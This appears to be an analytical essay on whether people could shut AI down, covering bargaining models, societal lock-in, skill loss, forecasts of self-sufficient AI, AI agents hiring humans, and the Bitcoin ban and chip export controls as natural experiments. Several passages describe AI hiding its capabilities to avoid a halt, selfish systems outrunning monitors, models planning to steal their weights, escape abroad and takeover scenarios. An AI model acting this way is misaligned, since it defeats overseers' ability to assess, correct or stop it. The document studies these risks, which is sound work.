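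In practice, suppliers would not decide independently. A government order could make them all refuse together, and a shared interest in revenue could make them all keep selling. If they always acted alike, the chance of a stop would be 50% whether AI needed all of them or only one. So coordination helps most where suppliers are interchangeable, and agreements between states could extend it across borders. Without coordination, the 3% chance of a stop is probably too high, because a supplier who expects the other four to keep selling would lose income by refusing and still not stop AI.

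### Stopping before the balance shifts

If people's leverage is going to shrink, they have a reason to use it early. In Mohseni's two-period model, people can halt development and keep their present deal, or let it continue and bargain again with a stronger AI.

Suppose people get 10 today. Next year AI will produce so much more that it could easily give them 20, but they will have so little bargaining power that it will only have to offer 5. AI would promise 20 now to avoid being halted, but nothing would force it to keep the promise. If people foresee this, they will halt development, and both sides will lose the extra output. A binding commitment would solve the problem, and Mohseni argues for making one while people still have the leverage to insist on it.

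An AI that cares somewhat about people can make such a halt more likely. In a numerical example, an AI that doesn't care about people leads to wasteful halts in 65% of possible future states. At a care level of 0.8, where 1 means the AI cares only about human welfare, the share rises to 86% because people already have much to protect. The share falls to zero only when the care level exceeds about 0.995.

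To halt an AI in time, people also have to know how capable it is. If they would halt any AI that proved highly capable, a capable AI does better by hiding its ability, whether or not it means any harm. In the model, it hides if what it loses by hiding is less than the value of being allowed to continue, multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. If continuing is worth 10 and tests catch 40% of the AIs that hide, it will hide as long as it loses less than 6 by doing so. People can then no longer rely on tests to find out how capable an AI is. Mohseni recommends against basing the decision to halt on capability alone, since that rule gives every capable system a reason to underperform.

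People might instead switch off misbehaving systems one at a time. Suppose well-behaved AIs leave people a quarter of the resources they control, selfish ones leave nothing, and AIs that keep more resources spread faster. If monitors catch half of the selfish systems and confiscate 40% of what they hold, the expected penalty is 20%. That is less than the 25% they gain by being selfish, so selfish systems take over. Shutting down every selfish system caught raises the expected penalty to 50%, and selfish systems die out. But if the monitors are AIs from the same population, detection gets worse as selfishness spreads. Once more than half of the systems are selfish, even shutting down every one caught fails to stop them.

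### What the bargaining model leaves out

Mohseni assumes that growing capability will make AI more independent, harder to hurt and better at bargaining, and will make conflict more harmful to people. But new jobs that only people can do might keep appearing, and AI could then remain dependent on people. Mohseni also concedes that an AI able to get everything it wanted without using people's resources would have no reason to leave people worse off. If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the second party in the model is the people who control it, and everyone else has to hope that those people care about them.

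The model's main limitation for assessing an off-switch is that it concerns bargaining and doesn't describe how a shutdown would work. For example, it leaves out time. A data centre with full fuel tanks and new chips is almost independent of people for a day, much less so for a month, and hardly at all for 20 years, so no single value of θ describes it. The relevant value depends on how long the AI needs to finish whatever it is doing.

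A threat works only if the other side knows about it and believes it, whereas a shutdown can come without warning. Some actors can make an effective threat but can't carry out a shutdown, or the reverse. ASML has enormous leverage but no way to turn off a chip, while a night-shift technician can unplug a network cable but has no leverage over an AI company, which could easily hire somebody else.

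### How society comes to need AI

The model also takes δ, people's loss if relations break down, as given. According to the lock-in argument, this loss will grow as society comes to need AI as much as AI needs society. Lock-in is a state in which people could stop a system but keep it running because they would lose too much by stopping it. This can happen even if the AI is not hostile and does not bargain.

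*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to run. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, which gives ordinary people money to spend and so influence over what companies produce. Governments need taxpayers, as well as police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxes and can more easily ignore their citizens.

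If AI does this work instead, people gradually lose the influence that came from being needed. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Workers will stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, and employers will stop teaching those skills, so human ability may decline before AI can do the job. Remedies can also create new dependence. For example, people who receive government support after losing their jobs depend more on the state, which no longer needs their taxes as much.

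This process would weaken an off-switch because AI would need people less, and because there would be fewer and less practised officials, engineers and police officers to carry out a shutdown.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a possible future in which AI runs supply chains too complicated for people to manage, and livelihoods depend on it as they now depend on the power grid. In the paper's words, "the cost of pressing the off switch grows more and more prohibitive". Armed forces could not give up AI without exposing themselves to rivals that had kept it. Eric Schmidt, one of the paper's co-authors, had suggested in 2016 that people would turn the computers off.

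The same work argues that states could sabotage each other's AI projects fairly easily. This is consistent with the claim about the off-switch, though the two seem to conflict. A data centre that a rival could easily attack can still be painful for its own country to close, because the shutdown would disrupt that country's own banks and hospitals.

Lock-in can persist even when everyone would be better off without it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts a standard model of technological lock-in, where a method becomes more attractive as more people use it. It adds that the quality of AI's work may fall as use spreads, because errors go unnoticed and people lose the ability to check the work.

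Suppose 100 organisations choose, one after another, how to do a new kind of work. Delegating to AI is worth 8 to the first of them, and doing the work themselves is worth 5. Each method becomes worth 0.1 more to its users with every organisation that adopts it, because partners and tools become compatible. The first organisation delegates and the others follow. By the time all 100 have done so, unnoticed errors have cut the basic value of delegating from 8 to 3, but compatibility adds 10, for a total of 13. Each organisation would get 15 if they all stopped delegating together. But one that stopped alone would get only about 5, so they all keep delegating unless somebody can coordinate the change.

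In their broader accounts, Kulveit and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues argue from incentives to show how dependence could build up. They do not measure how far it has gone or what people would lose in a shutdown today.

### Who would pull the plug?

Oliver Sourbut's *Can't we just unplug it?* names six properties that make any system hard to unplug: it gains power quickly, its power or harmful direction is hard to see, it has no single point of failure, other valuable things depend on it, it can defend itself, and it can copy itself or grow. A high degree of just one may be enough.

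Sourbut expects the first obstacle to shutting down AI to be people's dependence on it. Unplugging a system that is "too big to fail" harms other things people value, which gives them a reason to resist. This makes it unclear who the "we" in the question is. People may also fight to keep an AI running for non-financial reasons, such as regarding it as a friend or partner. Such resistance could arise even if the AI is far too weak to defend itself or escape.

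Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, a reply published alongside their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that companies are reluctant to switch off a source of revenue. When tests showed AI models planning to steal their own weights, companies kept the models online and found reasons to dismiss the incidents, such as that the test was artificial or the model was incompetent. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI smarter than people would hide its plans until it had escaped, perhaps to computers in a country that would refuse to turn them off.

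The evidence about companies' behaviour is relevant to present systems, but it concerns incidents in which nobody was hurt. A company might act differently after a disaster, under pressure from customers, courts and governments. The argument about escape depends on how good AI becomes at deception and hacking, and it would apply even if companies were willing to shut the AI down.

### Keeping delegation reversible

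Sienicki and Sienicki reply that lock-in is avoidable. Organisations can keep independent fallback systems, retain people who know how to do the work, and practise switching to the fallback. The fallback must not carry the same danger as the system it replaces. If a hospital replaces one AI with another copy of the same model, its services keep running but the dangerous model is still in use.

Retaining skills takes deliberate effort. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a study of experienced endoscopists who used AI assistance for 12 weeks. When they worked without it again, their detection rate for precancerous growths had dropped by 21%. In another study, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than others on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers caused no such decline.

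From results like these, Park and colleagues built a model in which practice builds skill and delegation erodes it. If *H* is human skill and *D* the fraction of work delegated, both between 0 and 1, then skill changes at the rate

dH/dt = a(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD

where *a* is the speed of learning and *b* the speed of forgetting. People delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others around them delegate. In simulations, skill stays above 0.8 as long as AI's ability is below 0.8 on the same scale. It drops to 0.59 when AI reaches 0.85, and to 0.16 at 0.9.

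There is little reason to trust the exact threshold, because Park and colleagues fitted the speed of forgetting for each of the four main skills to a single observed decline. GPT-4 passed the threshold in March 2023 by their own measure, an average of scores on exams and coding tests. The more robust lesson is that a small improvement in AI can cause a large loss of skill once people have little reason to practise.

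Park and colleagues also describe the loss as nearly irreversible, even if AI disappears, but in their equation skill recovers when people delegate nothing. It climbs from zero to 0.5 in about 4.6/*a*, roughly twice as long as it takes to climb from 0.5 to 0.9. In the model, people stay dependent mainly because a better AI remains available. A shutdown would remove that cause, but people would need the missing skills on its first day.

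The proposed remedy is regular practice. When people in the simulations do at least 20% of tasks without AI, they keep 92% more skill than in the baseline. Periodic AI failures raise skill 2.7-fold because they force people to cope without it. Planned outages could do the same and would also test the fallback systems.

Competition makes it hard for companies to keep up this remedy voluntarily. If human work costs ten times as much as AI work, a company that keeps a fifth of its tasks for people spends 2.8 times as much as a rival that gives every task to AI. Rules that bind all competitors in a country would remove the disadvantage there, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that companies will try harder to evade the rules as the savings grow, and that countries without such rules may pull ahead. The researchers therefore regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps.

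Societies also might not accept such a slide. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that speeds the process up but omit feedback that could slow or reverse it, such as political conflict and organised resistance. The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, boycotts and protest and explain why AI might weaken them. But it is a good reason not to treat lock-in as inevitable. The timing of resistance also matters, because a strike works only while employers still need the strikers.

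Fallback systems would also improve people's bargaining position in Mohseni's model, so preparing for a shutdown can be worthwhile even if nobody ever orders one. If a break with AI would leave people with only 20% of what they had before it, an AI with overwhelming bargaining power can push them down to that 20%. If preparation would let them keep 80%, they can refuse any deal that leaves them with less.

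## Forecasts: how long AI will need people, and how many

People's power over AI as its suppliers lasts only as long as AI needs them. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, defines the point at which that need would end. She describes self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

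Survival alone would require constant repairs. To grow, the AI could at first run more copies on the same chips by making its code more efficient, but those gains would end. It would then have to run the whole supply chain itself, from quartz mines to new power plants.

The definition covers what people have let AI do as well as what it could do. If AI could run power stations but people still ran them, and those people died, AI might not have enough robots to save the grid. Cotra expects such gaps to close within a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate their own work. She also expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining people could be replaced.

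If AI systems became self-sufficient, their need for people would no longer deter them from killing everyone. But Cotra thinks they could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while people still did essential physical jobs for them.

### Ten years or fifty

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk* between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about robotics and self-driving cars for the publication Understanding AI. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts a 10–20% chance on it never existing.

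Lee's main evidence is that machines spread slowly through the physical world even when they work. Six years earlier he had watched Starship's robots, which deliver lunch along pavements, and written that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still uncommon. Lee suspects that repairs, human help and thin profit margins held them back. A robot that could do most manual jobs would be worth far more than one that delivers lunch, so investors would put up with more trouble to build it. Starship is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to make robots reliable than of how fast a very profitable robot would spread.

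Lee and Cotra first disagree about robot bodies. Lee points out that a human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. A human body also works for decades, while a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because their software is poor, as was true of self-driving cars. Better software can partly make up for crude hardware. Denain and Rivière (2026) note in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Lee partly agrees, saying that if cheap, reliable robots had bad hands, people could redesign machines with bigger knobs.

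Software is less help with durability. If a robot runs for a week and another robot then needs a day to fix it, one seventh of the fleet's labour goes on repairs. If the repair takes a week, all of the fleet's labour does. A company can still use such robots by hiring human mechanics, but a self-sufficient AI couldn't.

Even once a good robot exists, huge numbers would have to be built. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Denain and Rivière suggest it could be quicker. They judge that if demand exploded at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If output then doubled every year and no robots wore out, the total would pass 100 million roughly six to nine years after demand exploded.

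Construction times and parts shortages limit that growth. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if funding is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into the force needed to lift a limb. According to Denain and Rivière, the world makes about 3 million a year of one common type. Each humanoid needs six of those, so production cannot exceed 500,000 humanoids a year until suppliers expand. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary managers and workers run everything. Robots that helped build other robots would speed up the later stages.

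### Unwritten knowledge and odd jobs

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan each have specific know-how, such as which settings keep one particular machine working. The gap between TSMC and Samsung also suggests that this kind of know-how is hard to replicate.

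Cotra thinks the problem may be overcome in two ways. Companies may train AI on these tasks because replacing scarce experts is profitable, or AI may learn quickly enough to start out doing a job badly and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that replacing the experts would be so profitable, because he supposes that fabs have already automated most of their routine work. Replacing the remaining staff would then save their wages without making many more chips. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more fabs. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, and Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, observed that efforts to move chipmaking to America keep running into a shortage of trained people.

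Cotra's case seems stronger for the fabs. If expertise is the bottleneck, as Lee suggests it may be, whoever captures it in software can sell many chips. But that incentive is much weaker further up the supply chain, where somebody has to climb telephone poles, crawl under floors to connect cables and fix the conveyor at a mine in Chile. Lee expects companies to use specialised robots for 95–99% of such jobs and hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than a robot that can do everything.

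Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these remaining tasks at about the same time. Programmers once wrote separate software for arithmetic and for chess, but AI learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time by training on a very broad range of text. Enormous quantities of text were already available for that training, whereas nobody has a similar record of what hands do. Lee's prediction doesn't account for an AI preparing to do without people. Companies keep a person for the last 1% because wages are low enough, but such an AI would not be choosing the cheapest method.

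### Routes that bypass robots

Cotra sees another path besides a humanoid workforce. A superintelligent system in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory research until they produced tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. With these machines, an AI could skip much of the industrial supply chain. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues similarly that a superintelligence could take over existing factories and DNA laboratories and use them to build the next stage of its own infrastructure. It points out that humans built a technological civilisation from nothing.

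Humans took tens of thousands of years to do it, though, and Lee thinks it may matter that their bodies, unlike machines, heal and reproduce without factories. Engineers have built aircraft that outperform birds in many ways, but they are nowhere near building one that can land on a branch and use as little energy as a bird. Machines that matched the human body might similarly need a different kind of technology, which could take decades to develop even with very capable AI. Lee and Cotra disagree about how fast systems far more intelligent than people could invent such things, and no experiment so far comes close to settling the question.

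### Two robots and a solar panel

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that an AI could start from much less than an industrial economy. In an online exchange, he imagined that everyone on Earth dies, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single solar-powered chip and controls two robots. The robots build more robots from scrap and collect more chips and solar panels from houses and data centres. Each chip runs another copy of the AI. Byrnes thinks these AIs and robots could eventually rebuild chipmaking.

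A critic objected that the grid would collapse within days and power generators would break within weeks or months, leaving the AI without electricity long before it could make anything. Byrnes replied that he had included the solar panel for this reason. Home solar systems often switch off when the grid fails, but a good electrical engineer could get around that with car batteries and wire. The critic, who had missed that the AI was off the grid, then agreed that it could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

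The AI wouldn't need to copy today's fabs. Byrnes suggested electron-beam lithography, which draws circuits with a beam of electrons. The machines can draw finer detail than ASML's and are far easier to build, but they are so slow that nobody would use them for mass production. An AI with no customers could fill square kilometres of warehouse with them and accept the slow production.

This scenario depends on several assumptions. Frontier models currently need many chips working together, so running a mind as able as von Neumann's on one chip would require a large gain in efficiency. The robots also have to multiply faster than they break, or waiting won't help the AI. If each lasts six months and helps to build one new robot in that time, the population stays at two forever, and a single bad accident ends it. Byrnes points to clumsy $20,000 robots that can vacuum and cook with a person steering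 them, but making an electric motor out of scrap is much harder than cooking a meal.

If Byrnes is right, the deterrent is weaker than AI Impacts supposes, because an AI could survive killing its suppliers without first automating industry. His scenario has no bearing on whether living people could switch an AI off, since any survivors who found its two robots and solar panel could easily destroy them. The critic's broader point also holds despite the concession. An AI that wrecked civilisation would lose most of its computing power and years of progress, so it has reason to wait until people have automated the economy for it.

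### How many people would be enough?

AI may need far fewer people long before it can do without them altogether. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI, and Lee agrees. They disagree about how far that number could fall while AI still needs some people.

Cotra describes an AI that knows how to do every job but can't do all the physical work itself. It directs people who wear cameras and earpieces, so they don't need any expertise. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, although he hopes people would refuse to live that way. This arrangement would remove the protection that unwritten knowledge gives, because the AI could use almost any healthy adult who follows instructions in place of a hard-to-replace fab technician with 20 years' experience.

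Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough if they worked alongside millions of robots, doing the small jobs that people still do in highly automated factories. Lee thinks the total would be in the tens of millions, though he later says it might be millions or hundreds of millions. His estimate is higher because he expects people to be needed at many separate sites. For example, if only a person can clear a certain kind of blockage in a mine, somebody has to be at that mine when it happens.

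Simple arithmetic initially supports Lee's view. If an economy needs the work of a billion people, automating 99% of it still leaves jobs for 10 million. Getting down to 1,000 people means automating 99.9999%. Building the robots would also take a large workforce. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would employ between 40,000 and 120,000 people, and that building the factories would take about 40,000 more. Those figures exclude workers at mines and parts suppliers. But an AI would not have to keep a whole modern economy going. It has no use for restaurants, clothing or most farming, and it could use stockpiles for years while it automated the remaining jobs.

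The number of people an AI needs affects who has to cooperate. An AI that needs 10 million people needs something like an economy, with functioning governments and employers. Cotra argues that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds, willing defectors or people acting under threat could be enough. Everyone else could then no longer stop the AI by refusing to work for it.

### Labour is not control

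Even an AI that needs millions of people may not be under their control. Most people work for pay or because a superior tells them to, and many do not know what their work is ultimately for. An AI acting through a company could pay wages in the usual way. If it gained influence over a government, soldiers and officials would receive its orders from their normal superiors.

AI agents have begun to hire people on a small scale. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks and pay people to do them. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 publicly listed tasks about two weeks after the launch. Software had posted 99 of them through channels designed for programs. The median pay was $25 per worker, and people had submitted 50,953 applications for 12,049 places.

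Workers could not reliably tell whether they were dealing with a person or a machine. The website labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human", including all 99 that had used the software channels. Some of those 99 were probably human, since anybody can write a script to post advertisements. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) adds that an agent on the site usually works for a company or developer, so there is often a person behind it. The tasks included checking that a shop exists at its address and holding up a sign for a photograph. Several tasks that Mehta and Deshkumar found were more worrying, such as opening accounts for somebody else to use.

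YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined the market again on 31 May. After the study removed promotions and similar listings, 779 tasks remained, of which 48.5% required action in the physical world. Only 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the poster, and those came from 20 display names. More than half of the 779 had already been cancelled, and two rival websites were almost empty. RentAHuman reported over 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST, which is roughly a thousand people for every task in the study. The market has plenty of people willing to take the work, at least for simple jobs, but it lacks AI agents with money and something useful to ask for. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions against generalising from one website over a few months.

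An AI could also divide a harmful project into tasks that each look innocent. People can withhold labour from an AI only if they know they are supplying it. If one worker photographed a gate and another delivered a parcel, neither would have a reason to refuse, because neither would see the plan.

Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, has put AI agents in charge of staff. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the workers. Fortune (2026) reports that at the company's café in Stockholm, an agent advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made job offers without human help.

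These agents have been poor managers. According to *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), the café's agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It then suggested using a high-speed oven, and staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes a San Francisco employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna, the store's AI manager, had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules, and people at the company then fired the employee. Another employee told Pirate Wires, in *The First Human Fired by AI*, that it was the easiest job he'd ever had.

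Stan notes that Andon Labs formally employs everyone at the shop, with guaranteed pay. The company also holds the lease, so it could close the shop at any time. The staff could quit, but the agent could advertise for replacements, and workers who are easy to replace have little leverage. In this case, whoever controls the money and the contracts holds the off-switch. An AI with its own funds might escape that control. On RentAHuman, 13 of the 303 tasks that Mehta and Deshkumar collected offered payment in cryptocurrency, which can move without a bank.

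### The evidence at the end of 2026

Cotra and Lee agreed on much of what would change their minds. Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, as a sign that he was wrong. He would also watch how much the robots cost and how easily they can be repaired. Cotra wants figures for the quality of robot hands and for how much of the AI supply chain robots already operate.

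The number of humanoid robots has risen. Denain and Rivière put 2025 production at about 16,000, with output doubling every six months since 2022. For shipments in the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100 from one research firm, over 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that Counterpoint recorded more than 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing its total for the year so far above 38,000.

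By Counterpoint's count, quarterly humanoid shipments rose from an average of about 11,000 in the first half to 16,000 in the third quarter, or doubled roughly every eight months. This rough estimate rests on very few data points, but it is close to the slower pace of nine months that Denain and Rivière assume for the end of 2027. If shipments kept doubling every eight months, annual output would reach 500,000 humanoids, the most that the present supply of reducers allows, in about two more years.

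By Lee's own test, this should make him somewhat less confident, but how much less depends on what the robots are used for. Denain and Rivière found that buyers in 2025 mostly wanted humanoids for research or marketing, since few could do useful work. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, reports some movement into industry, but according to Eastmoney, most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places. Robots working in such places are weak evidence that robots will soon maintain power stations. Sales figures also don't measure how often the robots break.

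Robots may create a new chokepoint. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), and two of them, Agibot and Unitree, hold about three quarters of the world market. AI would depend heavily on these few suppliers while it was replacing human workers with humanoids, but only until robots could build robots. As with chips, a halt in sales would also leave existing machines working.

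The evidence on fabs is much thinner. Cotra said somebody could survey how automated TSMC is and which steps of power production still need people. Without such a survey, neither side can show how quickly automation is replacing people in fabs, the most specialised part of the supply chain. Lee believes fabs have already automated most routine tasks, but admits this is a guess. The joint estimate that AI now needs tens of millions of people is also a guess.

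Forecasts about AI software have moved quickly. In spring 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that one of its members had moved their forecast for the arrival of an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give it up. By November everyone who wrote the group's latest update thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

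This news supports Cotra's forecast, which relies on rapid gains in intelligence, but it weakens Lee's less than one might expect, because Lee had already said that AI might have the necessary mental abilities within ten years. His doubts are about bodies, factories and repairs. In January, Cotra gave running a profitable vending machine as an example of something AI could not do at the time. Luna's shop had still not made a profit by August, although Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's most capable model.

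### What a forecast can settle

Cotra's and Lee's dates are informed judgements, not calculations from a model. They differ by 40 years, mostly because Cotra and Lee give different weight to past delays in robotics and to what very intelligent systems could invent. More data on humanoid robots will narrow the first disagreement but will hardly affect the second, because nobody has yet observed a system far more intelligent than people trying to invent anything.

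Forecasts this uncertain are still useful for planning. Someone who trusted both forecasters equally would put at least a 25% chance on self-sufficient AI by early 2036, even if Lee gave it no chance by then. A government that relied on AI needing people for several more decades would be taking a large risk. Assuming that the dependence is about to end would be just as rash, since Cotra herself calls self-sufficiency a late milestone.

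Knowing when AI will become self-sufficient is not enough to know whether people could stop it before then. If Lee is right, AI may need tens of millions of workers until the 2070s, but those workers may stay in their jobs because they need the wages or don't know whom they serve. Cotra proposes tracking how many people AI needs over time, which would be more informative than a single date. Officials could also count how many of those people know what they are supplying and could refuse.

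## Natural experiments: what happened when computing lost its supplies

Nobody has tried to stop AI worldwide by withholding its supplies, but parts of the computing industry have lost important ones, and these losses serve as natural experiments. China drove out its Bitcoin miners in 2021, the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022, and wars and a hurricane have deprived chipmakers of major sources of neon, quartz and helium. In each case, computing recovered or never stopped growing. The implications for an AI shutdown depend on who stopped the supply, how much of it they stopped, and who was trying to get it back.

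### China expels the Bitcoin miners

Bitcoin mining is a fair stand-in for AI because it also takes place in buildings full of specialised chips that turn electricity into computation for money. The machines guess numbers, and the owner of the first machine to guess correctly earns new bitcoins. Analysts measure the network's total speed, or hash rate, in exahashes per second (EH/s). One EH/s is a billion billion guesses a second. They can estimate the hash rate from the public record of winning guesses, so the effect of the ban is unusually easy to see.

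China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from 75% in 2019 to 44% in May 2021, when its machines ran at 70.9 exahashes per second (EH/s), according to Cambridge University data in *The Great Mining Migration* (2021). That month the central government called for a crackdown. Provinces then ordered mines to close, and officials in Sichuan told power companies to cut off electricity to 26 suspected sites by 20 June.

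The hash rate fell by about half in seven weeks, from 180.66 EH/s on 13 May to 84.79 EH/s on 2 July, according to Blockchain.com figures in Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin Hashrate Rebounds After China's Mining Operations Were Shut Down*. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives a lower point of 57.47 EH/s on 27 June, but estimates for a single day swing widely because a winning guess is partly luck. The smaller fall in the Blockchain.com figures also fits China's share. If China's 70.9 EH/s was 44% of the total, the rest of the world had about 90 EH/s, and miners there kept working.

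Dave Perrill, who ran the American mining company Compute North, expected the network to regain its peak in the second or third quarter of 2022, but it did so sooner, in about six months. Forkast, a news site, reported that the hash rate had reached 180.5 EH/s by then, also citing Blockchain.com data. In February 2022 the Cambridge centre recorded a new high of 248.11 EH/s.

Many miners had shipped their machines abroad in containers. By August 2021 the United States had 42.7 EH/s, Kazakhstan 21.9 and Canada 11.5. American mining had been growing before the ban, from 15.74 EH/s in January to 26.18 in June, so some of the recovery came from new machines rather than Chinese ones. By January 2022 American mining had reached 70.97 EH/s, the same as China's total before the ban.

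Bitcoin's design encouraged this recovery. The network pays out a fixed number of new coins, about 900 a day at the time, however many machines are competing. When half the machines went offline, each of the others earned roughly twice as many coins once the network had adjusted, so owners abroad had a strong reason to plug in more. AI has no such rule, but a ban in one country would send its customers to suppliers elsewhere and raise the price of computing there, which would similarly encourage those suppliers to add machines.

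Mining also resumed in China, or perhaps never stopped. The Cambridge centre's figures for China dropped to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 30.47 EH/s in September. Nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month, so the centre thinks many miners had probably kept going throughout and disguised their locations by routing their internet traffic through other countries. Underground miners also used electricity from outside the public grid and spread their machines over many small sites.

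By January 2022, China had 21% of the world's hash rate, or about 40 EH/s. That was over half of what it had before the ban, even though its government has great power over electricity companies and the internet. The figure is uncertain because the disguises that hid Chinese miners can mislead researchers in other ways. For example, the data place 3% of mining in Germany, where the centre knows of no significant mining.

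An AI company would find it harder than the miners did to move its hardware abroad. A mining machine, unlike a training cluster, is a small air-cooled box that needs only a slow internet connection. Small sites that only run finished models are more like Bitcoin mines. But shipping hardware across an ocean takes weeks, while a company can copy the model itself abroad in minutes, so an AI shut down in one country would need only spare chips in another to run again.

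China also let the owners keep their machines. If officials had seized them, the network would have needed new ones and taken longer to recover.

### American chips and Chinese buyers

In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Its aim was to slow a rival rather than to stop AI, and it has changed the restrictions repeatedly.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
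| October 2022 | Sellers need a licence for Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips and for much advanced chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | The rule extends to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had made for China with slower links between chips |
| December 2024 | Controls cover high-bandwidth memory |
| April 2025 | Sellers need a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 rule |
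| August 2025 | The government lets H20 sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue |
| January 2026 | Officials consider sales of the H200, which has more memory than the H100, case by case, and the government takes 25% |

Despite the early controls, Nvidia's revenue from China, which includes gaming chips, rose from $5.8 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $17.1 billion two years later. The chips that stayed legal were also useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about two months on 2,048 H800s. The H20 has only about 15% of the H100's raw computing power but faster memory, so it runs finished models well.

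Smugglers got some banned chips into China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into the country in 2024, with a best guess of 140,000. The range is wide because so little is known about where chips go after their first sale. In December 2025, American prosecutors said a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, and had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company.

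Chinese companies could also rent chips in data centres abroad, which American rules largely allowed. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, obtained probably more than two million processors from TSMC through an intermediary before TSMC stopped the shipments in 2024. Restrictions on even a critical supplier can therefore be evaded if the supplier doesn't know who its customer is.

Chinese factories have made up only part of the shortfall. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. China's government has nevertheless discouraged companies from buying the chips Nvidia is allowed to sell them, partly to guarantee customers for Chinese ones.

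The controls seem to have hurt Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. China also has far less AI computing capacity than the United States. Chinese models have still stayed close behind. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in early December 2026 the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

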